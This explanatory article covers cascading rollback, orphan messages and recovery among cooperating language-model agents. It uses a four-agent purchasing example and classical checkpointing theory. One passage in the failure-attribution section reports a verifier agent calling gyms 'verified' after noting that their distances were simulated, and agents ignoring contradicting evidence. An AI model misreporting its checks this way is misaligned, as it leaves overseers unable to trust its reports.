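# Cascading rollback and orphaned actions among cooperating language-model agents

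## Agents that act on one another's messages

Cascading rollback occurs when one part of a computer system returns to an earlier state and the parts that used its output have to do the same. It is an old problem in distributed computing, where programs on separate machines exchange messages and any of them may fail. It has come up again with AI agents, which send one another findings, plans and instructions, and some of which can spend money or write to customers. When one agent's mistake is discovered late, the others may already have relied on it. An orphaned action is one that an agent took because of a message the sender has since withdrawn.

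Few researchers have studied rollback specifically among agents that act on one another's messages. Most of the published work concerns a single agent, a user who changes a request halfway through, or agents that work at the same time and overwrite one another's files. Much of it also applies to errors that are found late, but each application needs its own justification.

### The parts of a pipeline

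An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading inputs, calling tools and sending messages. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) describes how the model and a surrounding program, the harness, divide the work. The model proposes a tool call, such as a web search or a payment. The harness checks that the agent has permission, makes the call and adds the result to the agent's context, which is the text the model reads next. The context holds the agent's instructions, the messages it has received, the results of its tool calls and the model's own earlier output. Unless the agent also keeps notes in a file, the context is its only record of what it has done and been told.

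Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as several model instances with separate contexts and the code that coordinates them. Typically a planner splits a goal into subtasks, and an orchestrator (which Mraz and colleagues describe as ordinary software) hands these to worker agents, one after another or in parallel. When one agent's output becomes another's input, the agents form a pipeline. The agent that produces the output is upstream, and the agents that use it, directly or through others, are downstream. An agent's position can change from one message to the next. For example, a planner that asks a researcher a question is upstream for the question and downstream for the answer.

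In the experimental "agent teams" feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each agent has a mailbox file on disk, and each message is an entry in that file. Once the recipient reads the entry, its context also contains the text, and restoring the sender to an earlier state does not remove that copy.

Keeping contexts separate is a major reason to use several agents. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support system in which one agent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history (a token is a word or a piece of one) and passes a summary of 50 to 100 tokens to the support agent. This keeps the support agent's context uncluttered, but that agent never sees the history, so it can't notice if the first agent misread it.

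Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how much harder errors become to spot as they travel down such a chain. Their pipeline had a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, each receiving only the previous agent's text. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output, across 140 questions about company filings, and had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims at every stage without access to the true figures. It caught 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's text and 50.9% in the reviewer's. The catch rate of a simple number-matching program that had the true figures also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%. This is probably because a growth rate calculated from a wrong cost figure no longer matches any number in the source, so the checker would have to work backwards through the calculation.

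The models in that experiment are old, and the rates would probably differ with current ones, but the mechanism does not depend much on the model. In one of Singh and Pawar's illustrations, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The analyst computes an increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain trouble, and the reviewer approves an internally consistent report. *Maat* (2026), a paper on checking the handoffs between agents, includes a commercial example in which an upstream agent makes up a discount and a downstream agent uses it to produce an incorrect invoice. Such errors can have a long detection delay, the time between an error and its discovery.

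In the four-agent experiment, the agents produced only text, so anyone who found the error could throw the report away and start again. An agent that has already sent an invoice can't undo that by starting again.

### What a checkpoint saves

A checkpoint is a saved state from which an agent can restart. Rollback means returning the agent to an earlier state and, where possible, undoing its changes. Which changes can be undone depends on what the checkpoint contains, which varies among existing products.

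LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, saves a snapshot of the workflow's state at every step, according to its developer, LangChain. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt. The checkpoint covers the conversation and the files changed by Claude Code's own editing tools, and the user can restore either one without the other. Rewinding a session in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) restores the session's data and saved files, according to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*. ADK keeps the undone requests in a log but leaves them out of what the model reads next, so the model "effectively forgets" them.

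These functions leave more unrestored than they restore. ADK does not restore data that several sessions share, and it leaves external systems to the developer. Claude Code does not restore files that the agent changed through shell commands or, in most cases, edits made by a subagent, a helper that the main agent has started. In an agent team, the rewind command acts on the lead agent's conversation. The lead can therefore return to a point before it gave an instruction, while the teammate that read the instruction still has it in context and keeps working.

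Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) generalize the distinction behind these gaps in *Revisable by Design* by splitting an agent's state into a pair, (*E*, *W*). *E* is the epistemic state, meaning the context and whatever the agent has gathered in it. Because *E* is only data, software can always cut it back to an earlier length. *W* is the world state: the files, database entries, sent messages and payments that the agent's actions have changed. Whether anyone can roll back *W* depends on those actions. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness for agents that extend themselves, has a separate label, "agent-reversible", for tools where the harness can restore the agent but the effect may already have reached the outside world.

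Restoring only *E* can cause an agent to repeat actions it has already taken. When an agent restarts from a LangGraph checkpoint, the later steps run again, and LangChain warns that this includes model calls and requests to outside services. An agent that has paid a supplier and then returned to a checkpoint from before the payment has no trace of the payment in its context, so it may well pay again. It may also behave differently in other respects because, as Mraz and colleagues point out, running a language model again samples a different output.

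*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, treats rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Even fewer systems can undo an effect that has already reached the outside world, such as a payment.

### Four classes of action

A rollback can always restore the agent's earlier context, so the difficulty comes from what the agent did outside that context. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on *W*.

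Some actions, such as reading a file or querying a database, change nothing in the world, so there is nothing to undo. Zhai and colleagues call these actions "idempotent", which is a slightly unfortunate name because the word normally describes an action that has the same effect whether it is performed once or twice. Switching a setting to "on" fits that description but does change something, so "no change" is a safer label.

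An action *a* is exactly reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. For example, an agent that has created a file can delete it.

A compensable action cannot be undone exactly, but a later action, called a compensation, can bring the world to an acceptable state. For example, an agent can cancel a booked ticket and lose only the cancellation fee. The idea comes from 1980s database research on long transactions.

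An action is irreversible if it cannot be compensated for, or can be only at a prohibitive cost. Zhai and colleagues give the examples of a settled financial transaction and the deletion of data with no backup.

The scheme was developed for a single agent whose user changes the request while the agent is working. It also applies to errors found late, because its classes describe what an action did to the world, regardless of why someone wants it undone. In both cases, once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, no planning can avoid the work of compensating for it.

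Exact reversibility is harder to achieve than the file example suggests. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for it: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the party that wants to restore it can do so without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. Among cooperating agents, the last condition is the easiest to break. If a downstream agent reads a file before its author deletes it, the deletion restores the disk but leaves what the agent read in its context.

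An edit that is exactly reversible when an agent makes it can also become harder to reverse later. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a text file, someone else edited a different paragraph, and the experimenters then restored the copy from before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work in all four versions of the file they tried. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. Where both edits had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file alone. These were small constructed cases, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

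Authors also disagree about how to classify some very common actions. Zhai and colleagues class an email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, takes the same view of a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation message. Waghmare and Sufi class the delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message. Each position fits some emails, since a correction is enough to fix a wrong delivery date but does nothing about a leaked password. A tool's name is therefore not enough to classify an action. Sufi, with an AI system's suggestions, rated 148 tools on Waghmare and Sufi's five-level scale, which adds "hard to recover" before "irreversible". Only 75 of those ratings matched the project's own draft labels.

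A message from one agent to another is hard to classify under any of these schemes. The sender has changed the world by sending it, but an operator who controls both agents can treat it as a change to the recipient's context, which can be undone as long as the recipient has not yet acted on it.

### A running example

Suppose a company runs four agents. Researcher R looks up stock and supplier data. Planner P decides what to do and instructs the other two agents. Buyer B pays suppliers, and notifier N writes to customers. The company needs 1,200 units of a product that its supplier sells in packs of 100, so the right order is 12 packs. R misreads the pack size as 10. Each agent saves its own checkpoints, which contain only its context.

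| Time | Agent | Event | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | R, P, B, N | Each agent saves a checkpoint | Yes |
| 10:02 | R → P | R sends stock data | Yes |
| 10:05 | P → N | P tells N that a customer's order will ship | Yes |
| 10:06 | N | N emails the customer | Yes |
| 10:07 | P | P saves a second checkpoint | Yes |
| 10:08 | P → R | P asks how many packs to buy | Yes |
| 10:09 | R | R saves a second checkpoint | Yes |
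| 10:11 | R | R misreads the pack size | No |
| 10:12 | R → P | R sends "120 packs" instead of 12 | No |
| 10:14 | P → B | P instructs B to buy 120 packs | No |
| 10:15 | B | B pays the supplier | No |
| 10:30 | Operator | A person finds the error | – |

The detection delay is 19 minutes, and the payment went out in the first four. Only R made a mistake. P and B acted correctly on the information they had, and N never received anything false.

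R has a checkpoint from two minutes before the error, and P has one from before the wrong message arrived. But P's checkpoint is also older than the question it sent at 10:08, and R's checkpoint already contains that question. If P returns to its checkpoint, R must go back further, to a state from before it received the question. Rollbacks can keep forcing one another further back in this way, which is known as the domino effect.

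No checkpoint contains the payment, and the company did need 12 of the 120 packs. B has to decide whether to seek a full or partial refund, and what to do if the supplier has already shipped.

The rollback may affect the email to the customer, even though N sent it five minutes before R's error and everything in it was true. N sent it because of a message from P, and P is one of the agents that may have to be rolled back. If P returns to a state from before 10:05, the email will depend on a message that P, in its restored state, has not sent.

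## The domino effect and orphan messages in distributed checkpointing

The rules for working out how far a rollback must spread date from the 1970s and 1980s, when the cooperating parties were ordinary programs. Brian Randell introduced the term "domino effect" in *System structure for software fault tolerance* (1975). *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) describes it as the danger that a single error makes several interacting processes (running programs, each with its own memory) lose all their ability to recover, because their individual recovery strategies are uncoordinated. The 1975 paper also proposed a remedy, which Randell called conversations.

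Randell was mainly concerned with software design mistakes, where a program keeps running but produces something wrong. The theory that followed is mostly about crashes. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) covers only processes that stop, lose the contents of their memory and restart from a saved state. R's misread pack size is closer to Randell's original problem. Still, the rules about which saved states are consistent with each other do not depend on the reason for the rollback, so they apply unchanged to errors found late.

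### Consistent states, orphans and messages in transit

A global state is the state of every process, together with any messages still on their way between them. After a rollback the global state is a patchwork, with one process back at 10:09, another back at 10:07 and the rest where they were. Elnozahy and colleagues use a test for such patchworks that Chandy and Lamport published in 1985. A global state is consistent if, for every message *m* from process *i* to process *j*:

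*j*'s state records receiving *m* ⇒ *i*'s state records sending *m*

In a consistent global state, every message that has been received has also been sent, though a sent message may still be in transit. If process *i* is restored to a point before it sent a message that process *j* has received, the message is an orphan and the global state is inconsistent. No correct run could pass through such a state, because a message can't arrive before it is sent.

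If *i* has sent a message that *j* has not yet received, the message is in transit. This causes no inconsistency, because it looks the same as a message still crossing the network, but the message can be lost. Suppose P returned to 10:00 and R stayed where it was. R's state would record sending the 10:02 stock data, P's would not record receiving it, and R would have no reason to send it again. If the system guarantees delivery of every message, the recovery software therefore has to save messages in transit and deliver them after the restart. Without that guarantee, the software can ignore them, because the processes must already cope with lost messages.

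Under this definition, checkpoints can be consistent even if they were taken at different times. If R had a checkpoint from 10:03, it would be consistent with P's checkpoint from 10:07, because no message passed between them in those four minutes. R's actual checkpoint from 10:09 is closer in time to P's but inconsistent with it, because it includes a question that P sent at 10:08. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, the restored state need not be one that ever existed, as long as a correct run could have produced it, given what the system has already shown the outside world.

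An agent's record of receiving a message is the text in its context. The classical test counts every recorded receipt, whether or not the receiver used the message. A message that N received from P and ignored would still be an orphan if P rolled back to a state from before sending it.

### Computing the recovery line

The recovery line is the latest consistent set of checkpoints, one for each process. As they run, the processes record which messages passed between which checkpoints, because the recovery software needs this information to find the line.

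The symbol *c*(*i*, *x*) denotes checkpoint number *x* of process *i*, and *I*(*i*, *x*) denotes the interval of work that ends with that checkpoint. When process *i* sends a message during *I*(*i*, *x*), it attaches the pair (*i*, *x*). The receiver, during its own interval *I*(*j*, *y*), records that *I*(*j*, *y*) depends on *I*(*i*, *x*) and saves the record with its next checkpoint. Elnozahy and colleagues report that tagging messages this way adds no measurable overhead. After a failure, the recovering process requests these records from all the other processes, which pause, send them and wait for instructions on where to restart.

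The notes define a rollback-dependency graph, a method that Bhargava and Lian published in 1988. It has a node for each checkpoint and one for each process's present, unsaved state. There are two kinds of edge:

- *c*(*i*, *x*) → *c*(*i*, *x* + 1), from each node to the next one of the same process.
- *c*(*i*, *x*) → *c*(*j*, *y*), between different processes, if *i* sent a message during *I*(*i*, *x*) and *j* received it during *I*(*j*, *y*).

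An edge from one node to another means that if the work leading up to the first is discarded, the work leading up to the second must be discarded too. The software marks the present state of the failed process, then every node reachable from it along the edges. The last unmarked node of each process belongs to the recovery line. If that node is the process's present state, the process continues without rolling back.

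No orphan survives this procedure. If a message was sent after its sender's checkpoint on the line, it was sent in an interval that ends at a marked node. The message's edge leads from that node to a node of the receiver, so the receiving node and every later node of the receiver are marked too. The receiver's node on the line is unmarked, so it comes from before the message arrived, and the message is not an orphan.

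### The running example goes back to 10:00

R, P, B and N have six checkpoints in total and one present state each, which makes ten nodes. At the time of discovery, the present states are those at 10:30. Six edges connect successive states of the same agent, and each of the five messages adds one more edge.

| Message | Edge from | Edge to |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02, R sends P stock data | R 10:09 | P 10:07 |
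| 10:05, P tells N the order will ship | P 10:07 | N 10:30 |
| 10:08, P asks R how many packs | P 10:30 | R 10:09 |
| 10:12, R answers "120 packs" | R 10:30 | P 10:30 |
| 10:14, P instructs B to buy | P 10:30 | B 10:30 |

In the first row, for example, R sent the stock data in the interval that ends with its 10:09 checkpoint, and P received it in the interval that ends with its 10:07 checkpoint.

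R made its mistake at 10:11, after its last checkpoint, so the marking starts at R 10:30, as it would after a crash. (If R had made the mistake before 10:09, its second checkpoint would contain the error and the marking would start there.) R returns to 10:09, which unsends its 10:12 answer. P can't keep a state that includes that answer, so it returns to 10:07. This unsends P's 10:08 question, which R's 10:09 checkpoint includes, so R has to return to 10:00. That unsends the 10:02 stock data, which P's 10:07 checkpoint includes, so P returns to 10:00 as well.

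B and N must then return to 10:00, because at that time P had not yet told B to buy anything or told N that an order would ship. All six later nodes are marked, so the recovery line consists of the agents' four initial checkpoints.

Checking every combination of checkpoints gives the same result. R and P have two checkpoints each, so there are four combinations. If R is at 10:09, it has a question that P has not asked, whichever checkpoint P uses. If R is at 10:00 and P is at 10:07, P has data that R has not sent. The only combination that works is both at 10:00.

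The rollback undoes the sending of all five messages, although only two carried the error, because the consistency test compares records of sending and receiving and doesn't check whether a message was true. Like B's payment, N's accurate email becomes an orphaned action, because at the recovery line no agent has told N to write it. If P processes the order again and sends N the same message, the customer may get a second email.

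### Why R had to move twice

R could have stayed at 10:09 if no path had led from its discarded work back to its earlier work. Edges between states of the same agent run forward in time, so a path from R 10:30 to R 10:09 must leave R through one message and return through another. Here it leaves through R's answer to P and returns through P's question. A longer path, from R to P to B and back to R, could have the same effect.

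No such path exists in a strictly one-way pipeline. Suppose P had never asked its question and R had sent the wrong number unprompted. R would return to 10:09, P to 10:07, and B to 10:00, with B losing only the payment step. N would not roll back, and the email would be safe, because P had already sent the 10:05 message by 10:07.

One-way traffic also limits how far each downstream agent must roll back. Suppose every agent saves a checkpoint at least every *T* minutes. R returns to a point at most *T* before its error. P needs a checkpoint from before the first message that R's rollback undid, which can be up to another *T* earlier. If the longest route from R to an agent has *k* messages, that agent goes back at most (*k* + 1)*T* before the error. B is two messages from R, so with checkpoints every ten minutes it goes back at most half an hour before the error. If messages can lead back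 to their sender, routes have no maximum length, and the only certain limit is the start of the work.

In a one-way pipeline, rollback spreads only downstream, but gaps between checkpoints can still make it undo correct work that the error didn't affect. If P had skipped its 10:07 checkpoint, it would have had to return to 10:00 after the wrong answer, undoing the send of its true message to N.

Two-way traffic does not force the whole system to start again when the checkpoints are in the right places. If R had saved its second checkpoint at 10:07 instead of 10:09, with every message unchanged, that checkpoint would include sending the stock data but not receiving the question. P's 10:07 checkpoint includes receiving the data but not asking the question, so the two checkpoints would be consistent. Both agents would restart from 10:07, B would return to 10:00, and N would carry on with its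 email intact.

Elnozahy and colleagues describe Netzer and Xu's 1995 result that a checkpoint is useless, meaning it can never be part of a consistent set, if and only if it lies on a zigzag cycle. A zigzag cycle is a chain of messages that starts after the checkpoint and ends before it. Each process in the chain may send the next message before receiving the previous one, as long as it does both between the same two checkpoints.

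P's second checkpoint, taken at 10:07, lies on such a cycle. P sent the question after the checkpoint, and R received it at 10:08. R had taken no checkpoint between sending its stock data at 10:02 and receiving the question, and P had received that data before 10:07. The checkpoint was therefore useless for any rollback from 10:08, three minutes before R made its mistake, whichever agent failed.

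P's own records would not have revealed this, because P's checkpoint was recent and complete and the problem was the timing of R's checkpoint. A system can avoid the problem by coordinating its checkpoints, or by making R save one before it accepts the question. Claude Code's checkpoints are tied to the user's prompts rather than to the messages its agents send one another. Conversations between a planner and its workers are also two-way almost by definition, so both conditions for the domino effect can easily occur together among agents. How often they lead to a long rollback depends on message patterns that the classical theory does not specify.

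### Logging and replay

Rollback can spread when processes rely on checkpoints alone, because a process that fails loses everything it did after its last checkpoint. If it could repeat that work exactly, it would send the same messages again and no other process would have to roll back, which is the idea behind log-based recovery.

Log-based recovery assumes piecewise determinism, meaning that a process's run consists of stretches in which each step follows entirely from the process's present state. Each stretch begins with an event the process could not have predicted, such as the arrival of a message or a reading from a device. For each of these nondeterministic events, the system saves a determinant, which is the information needed to replay it. Sending a message needs no determinant because it follows from the process's state.

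Suppose that R is an ordinary deterministic program. It correctly works out that the company needs 12 packs, sends the answer at 10:12 and crashes at 10:13. With checkpoints alone, the agents would roll back to 10:00, as before. With a log, R restarts from 10:09 and the recovery software feeds it the supplier data it had read, in the original order. R does the same calculation and sends "12 packs" again. P already has that message, so the communication software recognizes the repeat by its sequence number and drops it. R's restored state now includes sending the answer, so there is no orphan and P, B and N do not have to roll back.

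The useless checkpoint is harmless here too. R can rebuild its state from any moment for which the log is complete, including moments between checkpoints, so it no longer needs a checkpoint that matches one of P's. Elnozahy and colleagues conclude that with logging, processes can generally save checkpoints at any time without risking the domino effect.

### Orphans when the log is incomplete

"Orphan" has a second meaning in logging, where an orphan message is one that recovery is not guaranteed to reproduce, and an orphan process is a surviving process whose state depends on an event that cannot be replayed.

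A version of the survey's example, with the agents again treated as ordinary programs, shows how this happens. R receives stock figures from outside and sends P a quantity, and P sends B an order. R and P then crash before either has logged what it received. R can restart, but it may not receive the same figures in the same sequence, so it may not send the same quantity. Without that quantity, P may not send the same order. B has not crashed, but the order it received is now an orphan, so B must roll back.

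The two meanings are closely related. Checkpoint-based recovery compares saved checkpoints, while log-based recovery compares the latest states that the processes can rebuild. P can rebuild its state only up to the point before R's quantity arrived, when P had not yet sent B an order. Once P has recovered to that point, B's order is therefore an orphan in the first sense too.

Elnozahy and colleagues give an exact condition for avoiding orphan processes. For an event *e*, let Depend(*e*) be the set of processes whose state depends on it, and let Log(*e*) be the set of processes that have a copy of its determinant in memory. Stable(*e*) is true once the determinant is in storage that survives crashes. There are no orphans if

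∀*e*: ¬Stable(*e*) ⇒ Depend(*e*) ⊆ Log(*e*)

Until an event is safely in storage, every process that depends on it must have its own copy of the event's determinant. Then, if all the processes with a copy crash, no surviving process depends on the event.

The simplest way to meet the condition, called pessimistic logging, is to write each determinant to storage before the event can affect anything. P would have to wait for the disk before acting on R's answer. Causal logging avoids most of this waiting by having each process attach the unsaved determinants it knows about to its outgoing messages. B would then receive P's order along with a record of what P had received before sending it.

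Optimistic logging lets processes keep running while it writes the determinants in the background. A crash before the write finishes can create orphans, which the system then finds and rolls back. Elnozahy and colleagues note that every commercial implementation of message logging they knew of in 2002 was pessimistic, because pessimistic logging made recovery simpler.

The optimistic method can also cause exponentially many rollbacks, a problem relevant to agents that pass on bad news. Suppose every process that rolls back announces it to all the others. If the announcements arrive in an unlucky order, a process may roll back a little in response to its neighbour's rollback, then roll back further when it hears of the original failure. In the survey's construction, one failure makes the *i*th process in the chain roll back 2^(*i*−1) times, so the tenth rolls back 512 times. Two known fixes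 are to broadcast only the original failure, or to attach the original announcement to every later one, so that each process can go straight to its final position.

### What must hold for recovery to work

Replay is useful under the fail-stop model that Elnozahy and colleagues assume, in which a process that fails loses its memory and stops without first sending anything wrong. Every message it sent before the crash is therefore worth reproducing. They explicitly exclude other kinds of failure, including those in which a process keeps running and behaves arbitrarily. R kept running and sent a wrong number, and a perfect replay of R from 10:09 would send it again.

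The system must also identify and log every nondeterministic event, because a process can't reliably replay anything that came after an unlogged one. This was hard even with conventional programs. A program that reads the clock will get a different time on the second run, so the recovery software has to supply the logged time instead. It has to repeat requests that change the program's environment, such as one for more memory, and ensure that the result is the same. It also has to deliver interruptions from the operating system at the same point in the program as before. One technique does this by counting the instructions between interruptions, and a study cited in the survey measured its overhead at under 6% for a variety of programs.

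The last assumption is about the outside world, which Elnozahy and colleagues model as an extra process that never fails, keeps no state, takes no part in recovery and cannot roll back. Their examples are a printer, which can't erase a character it has printed, and a cash machine, which can't recover money it has paid out. Inputs from outside can be just as hard to repeat, so a common precaution is to save each one before the program uses it. If a supplier changes its stock page after R has read it, R can get the same data again only from a saved copy.

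The survey uses a criterion from Strom and Yemini (1985), under which a system recovers correctly if its internal state is consistent with its observable behavior before the failure. After all four agents roll back to 10:00, their records agree with one another. But the supplier has a payment that B has no record of making, and the customer has an email that N has no record of sending. Both are orphans, and the outside world can't be rolled back to remove them, so by that criterion the agents have not recovered correctly.

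The usual safeguard is to hold back an output until the system can guarantee that it can recover the state that produced it. N could not guarantee this by itself at 10:06, because the email's safety depended on where P and R would save their next checkpoints and what messages they would exchange in between.

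## Which classical assumptions fail for language models

The procedure for finding a recovery line uses only the record of messages and checkpoints, so it works for language models too. But the recovery methods built on it also rely on assumptions that generally don't hold for language models. They require a process to stop when it fails, and those that use logs also require it to repeat its work exactly when it runs again.

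### The latest checkpoint may already contain the error

Recovery software can restore a crashed process from its latest checkpoints because a crash leaves only good ones behind, but an agent that makes a mistake usually keeps running and saving checkpoints. Suppose all four agents in the running example had saved another checkpoint at 10:20. They exchanged no messages after 10:14, so these checkpoints would be consistent. Restoring them would return R to a state with the wrong pack size in its context and B to a state in which it had already paid.

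The marking procedure therefore has to start where the error entered, and someone has to find that point first. If the estimate is too late, the restored state still contains the error. If it is too early, the agents lose correct work and undo the sending of more messages, which may force other agents to roll back further.

### Finding the originating step

Researchers call this problem failure attribution. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. A failed run can contain several decisive errors. In the running example, correcting either R's reading at 10:11 or P's instruction at 10:14 would have prevented the bad payment. Researchers usually look for the earliest one.

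*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes step accuracy, the share of runs in which a method identifies the right step, from agent accuracy, the share in which it identifies the right agent. An operator needs to know the step to roll back, because knowing which agent made the mistake isn't enough to determine which of that agent's checkpoints is safe.

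Step accuracy has risen quickly. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) cites 14.2% as the best result from logs alone on Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed multi-agent runs. *DeFA* (2026), which connects each step to those it drew on and those it affected, reaches 52.7% on one benchmark with the model GLM-5.2. It beats the best competing method but still misses the exact step in nearly half of the runs.

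Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one controlled error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so the origin of the failure is known in all 12,326 runs. On the text runs, a simple method that goes through the log step by step finds the exact step of the error in 66.0% to 71.7% of cases, depending on the model, and comes within three steps in about 87%.

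A rollback can work even if the estimate of the faulty step is slightly off. If the operator restores a run to three steps before the estimate, the restored state will be free of the error in at least those 87% of cases, though a few correct steps will be lost. This works less well on long runs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) measured how far several methods' estimates were from the true step, using a small, 7-billion-parameter model. On the short, automatically generated runs in Who&When, most estimates were within five steps. On the longer, hand-crafted runs, many were more than 30 steps off.

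Runs with planted errors are also simpler than natural failures, because each contains exactly one error. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) used failed runs in which annotators had marked every error, and these runs often contained several linked errors. Their method uses a graph of which kinds of error tend to lead to which others. With Mistral-Small-3.1, it raised the score for naming both the type and the location of errors from 3.8 to 12.3 out of 100 on question-answering tasks, but lowered it from 1.6 to 0.9 on software tasks. If a run contains two independent errors, rolling back to just before the later one leaves the earlier one in place.

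A method can also change a step and see what happens, instead of judging from the log. Bonagiri and colleagues replaced one step of a failed run with a corrected version and checked whether the run now succeeded. They reran the later steps only for programming tasks. For the others, such as maths problems and medical web searches, a model predicted the outcome. They tried three corrections per step and repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. All the runs involved a single agent and tasks with checkable answers.

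A successful repair shows that changing a step could have saved the run. Changing a later step might also have saved it, so the tester still has to look for the earliest step whose change would have worked. Among cooperating agents, each test would repeat any payments and emails that came after the changed step, unless the tester replaced live services with simulated ones.

### Where errors enter and what would have stopped them

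Returning to the right step helps only if the agent then does something different. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find where errors entered and which controls could have reached them. Eighty-eight runs came from Who&When and seven from a second public collection. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field record, tracing the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure.

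In the Who&When runs, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The failure appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, and in one run 126 steps later. Human annotators had labelled a decisive step in each of these runs. The fault came before that step in 37 runs, at that step in 40 and after it in 11. When the fault came before, a plan or list of facts usually contained the wrong assumption already, and the labelled step acted on it. Rolling back to the labelled step would have restored a context that still contained the assumption.

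Of the 95 faults, 40 were wrong decisions made with adequate information and 25 were fabricated facts or results. Ten were misread or dropped observations, like R's pack size. These took the longest to surface, a median of 8.5 steps compared with 5 for fabrications, though ten cases is a small sample.

In 68 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In one run, a verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. No response fully removed the faulty state, because the agents typically made a new plan based on the same belief as the old one.

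Wang and colleagues also judged which controls would have both noticed the fault and reached the affected state. The most frequent were these:

| Control | Runs reached, of 95 |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 70 |
| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 64 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 |
| Rules for stopping a stalled run | 38 |
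| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 |

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the fault had spread to shared state, which restoring the agent would not have changed.

These figures are judgments from reading logs. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agents with the controls in place, and report a human check of only the 11 runs in which the fault came after the labelled step. A language model can also make a different plan the second time, so some of the 56 runs might have recovered. The runs took place in sandboxes, where almost no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study can't show how often the effects of a payment or an email remain after a rollback.

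On the Who&When benchmark, a method can score well by blaming an agent for a failure of the surrounding software. In 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and in 25 of these the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs.

### Running the model again

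Every model call breaks the piecewise determinism that log-based recovery relies on, because the same input can produce different outputs. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely token every time, does not fully prevent this. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining variation to rounding in GPU arithmetic.

Recovery software could log the model's outputs and replay them, but then R would send "120 packs" again. If the software has the model generate a new output instead, R may read the pack size correctly this time. But if R restarts from 10:00, it also has to regenerate the stock data it sent at 10:02, which was right the first time.

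A compromise is to replay the log up to the error and generate new output from there. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a recovery system for single agents that does this. The system restores earlier model outputs and tool results from its log without calling the model or the tools again. The agent then continues from the chosen point.

Using this approach for all four agents in the running example would avoid the long rollback to 10:00. R could return to just before it misread the pack size, P to just before it received the wrong answer, and B to just before it received the instruction to buy. N would not have to roll back, because P would still have sent it the true message. These states are consistent, and the software can rebuild them even though the model is unpredictable, because rebuilding only requires copying what the model wrote before.

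The compromise depends on a good estimate of where the error entered, because a replay that runs past that point restores the error. After the restart point, R may word its messages differently or send different ones, so the other agents can't rely on it to reproduce the messages they have already received.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often repeated work differs. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five checkpoint systems, restored a random checkpoint from each run and repeated the later work three times. In 67.7% of the 1,735 runs, the repeated work diverged in a way that could change the task's outcome. Divergence was more likely when the restored state left open what to do next or what counted as a correct result.

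Runs that take different steps can still end in the same outcome. Zhuang and colleagues ran each of 656 combinations of task, model and recovery strategy three times from scratch. In 74.7% of the combinations, all three runs succeeded or all three failed. In the rest, the outcomes were mixed, so the result of one run was a poor guide to the next.

Another classical assumption is that a checkpoint captures a process at one moment. Wu and colleagues found 489 executions in which a single agent's restored state was internally inconsistent. All of them used Hermes or Cline, two systems that can restore an agent's files and its conversation to different points. An agent might restart with a conversation that shows the tests passing, but with files from before the fix that was tested. E2B, which saves the files and memory of an entire virtual machine together, had no such cases.

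### Paying twice

Payment services often prevent duplicate payments by having the client attach a unique identifier to each request. If the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the earlier result without paying again. This protects a program that resends a stored request. But an agent restored to a point before the payment no longer has that request, so it writes a new one with a new identifier, and the service treats it as a new payment.

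Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that detected duplicates by their identifiers. When they restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before the payment, the bank paid twice in all ten trials, but it never did so in ten trials without a restore.

They also collected reports of repeated or leftover side effects from 12 agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Google's ADK and Claude Code. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The reports describe CrewAI resending emails, retries in n8n repeating charges, and an undo in Cursor reverting the work of unrelated agents. Some of these problems don't involve a restored checkpoint, and bug reports don't show how often they happen.

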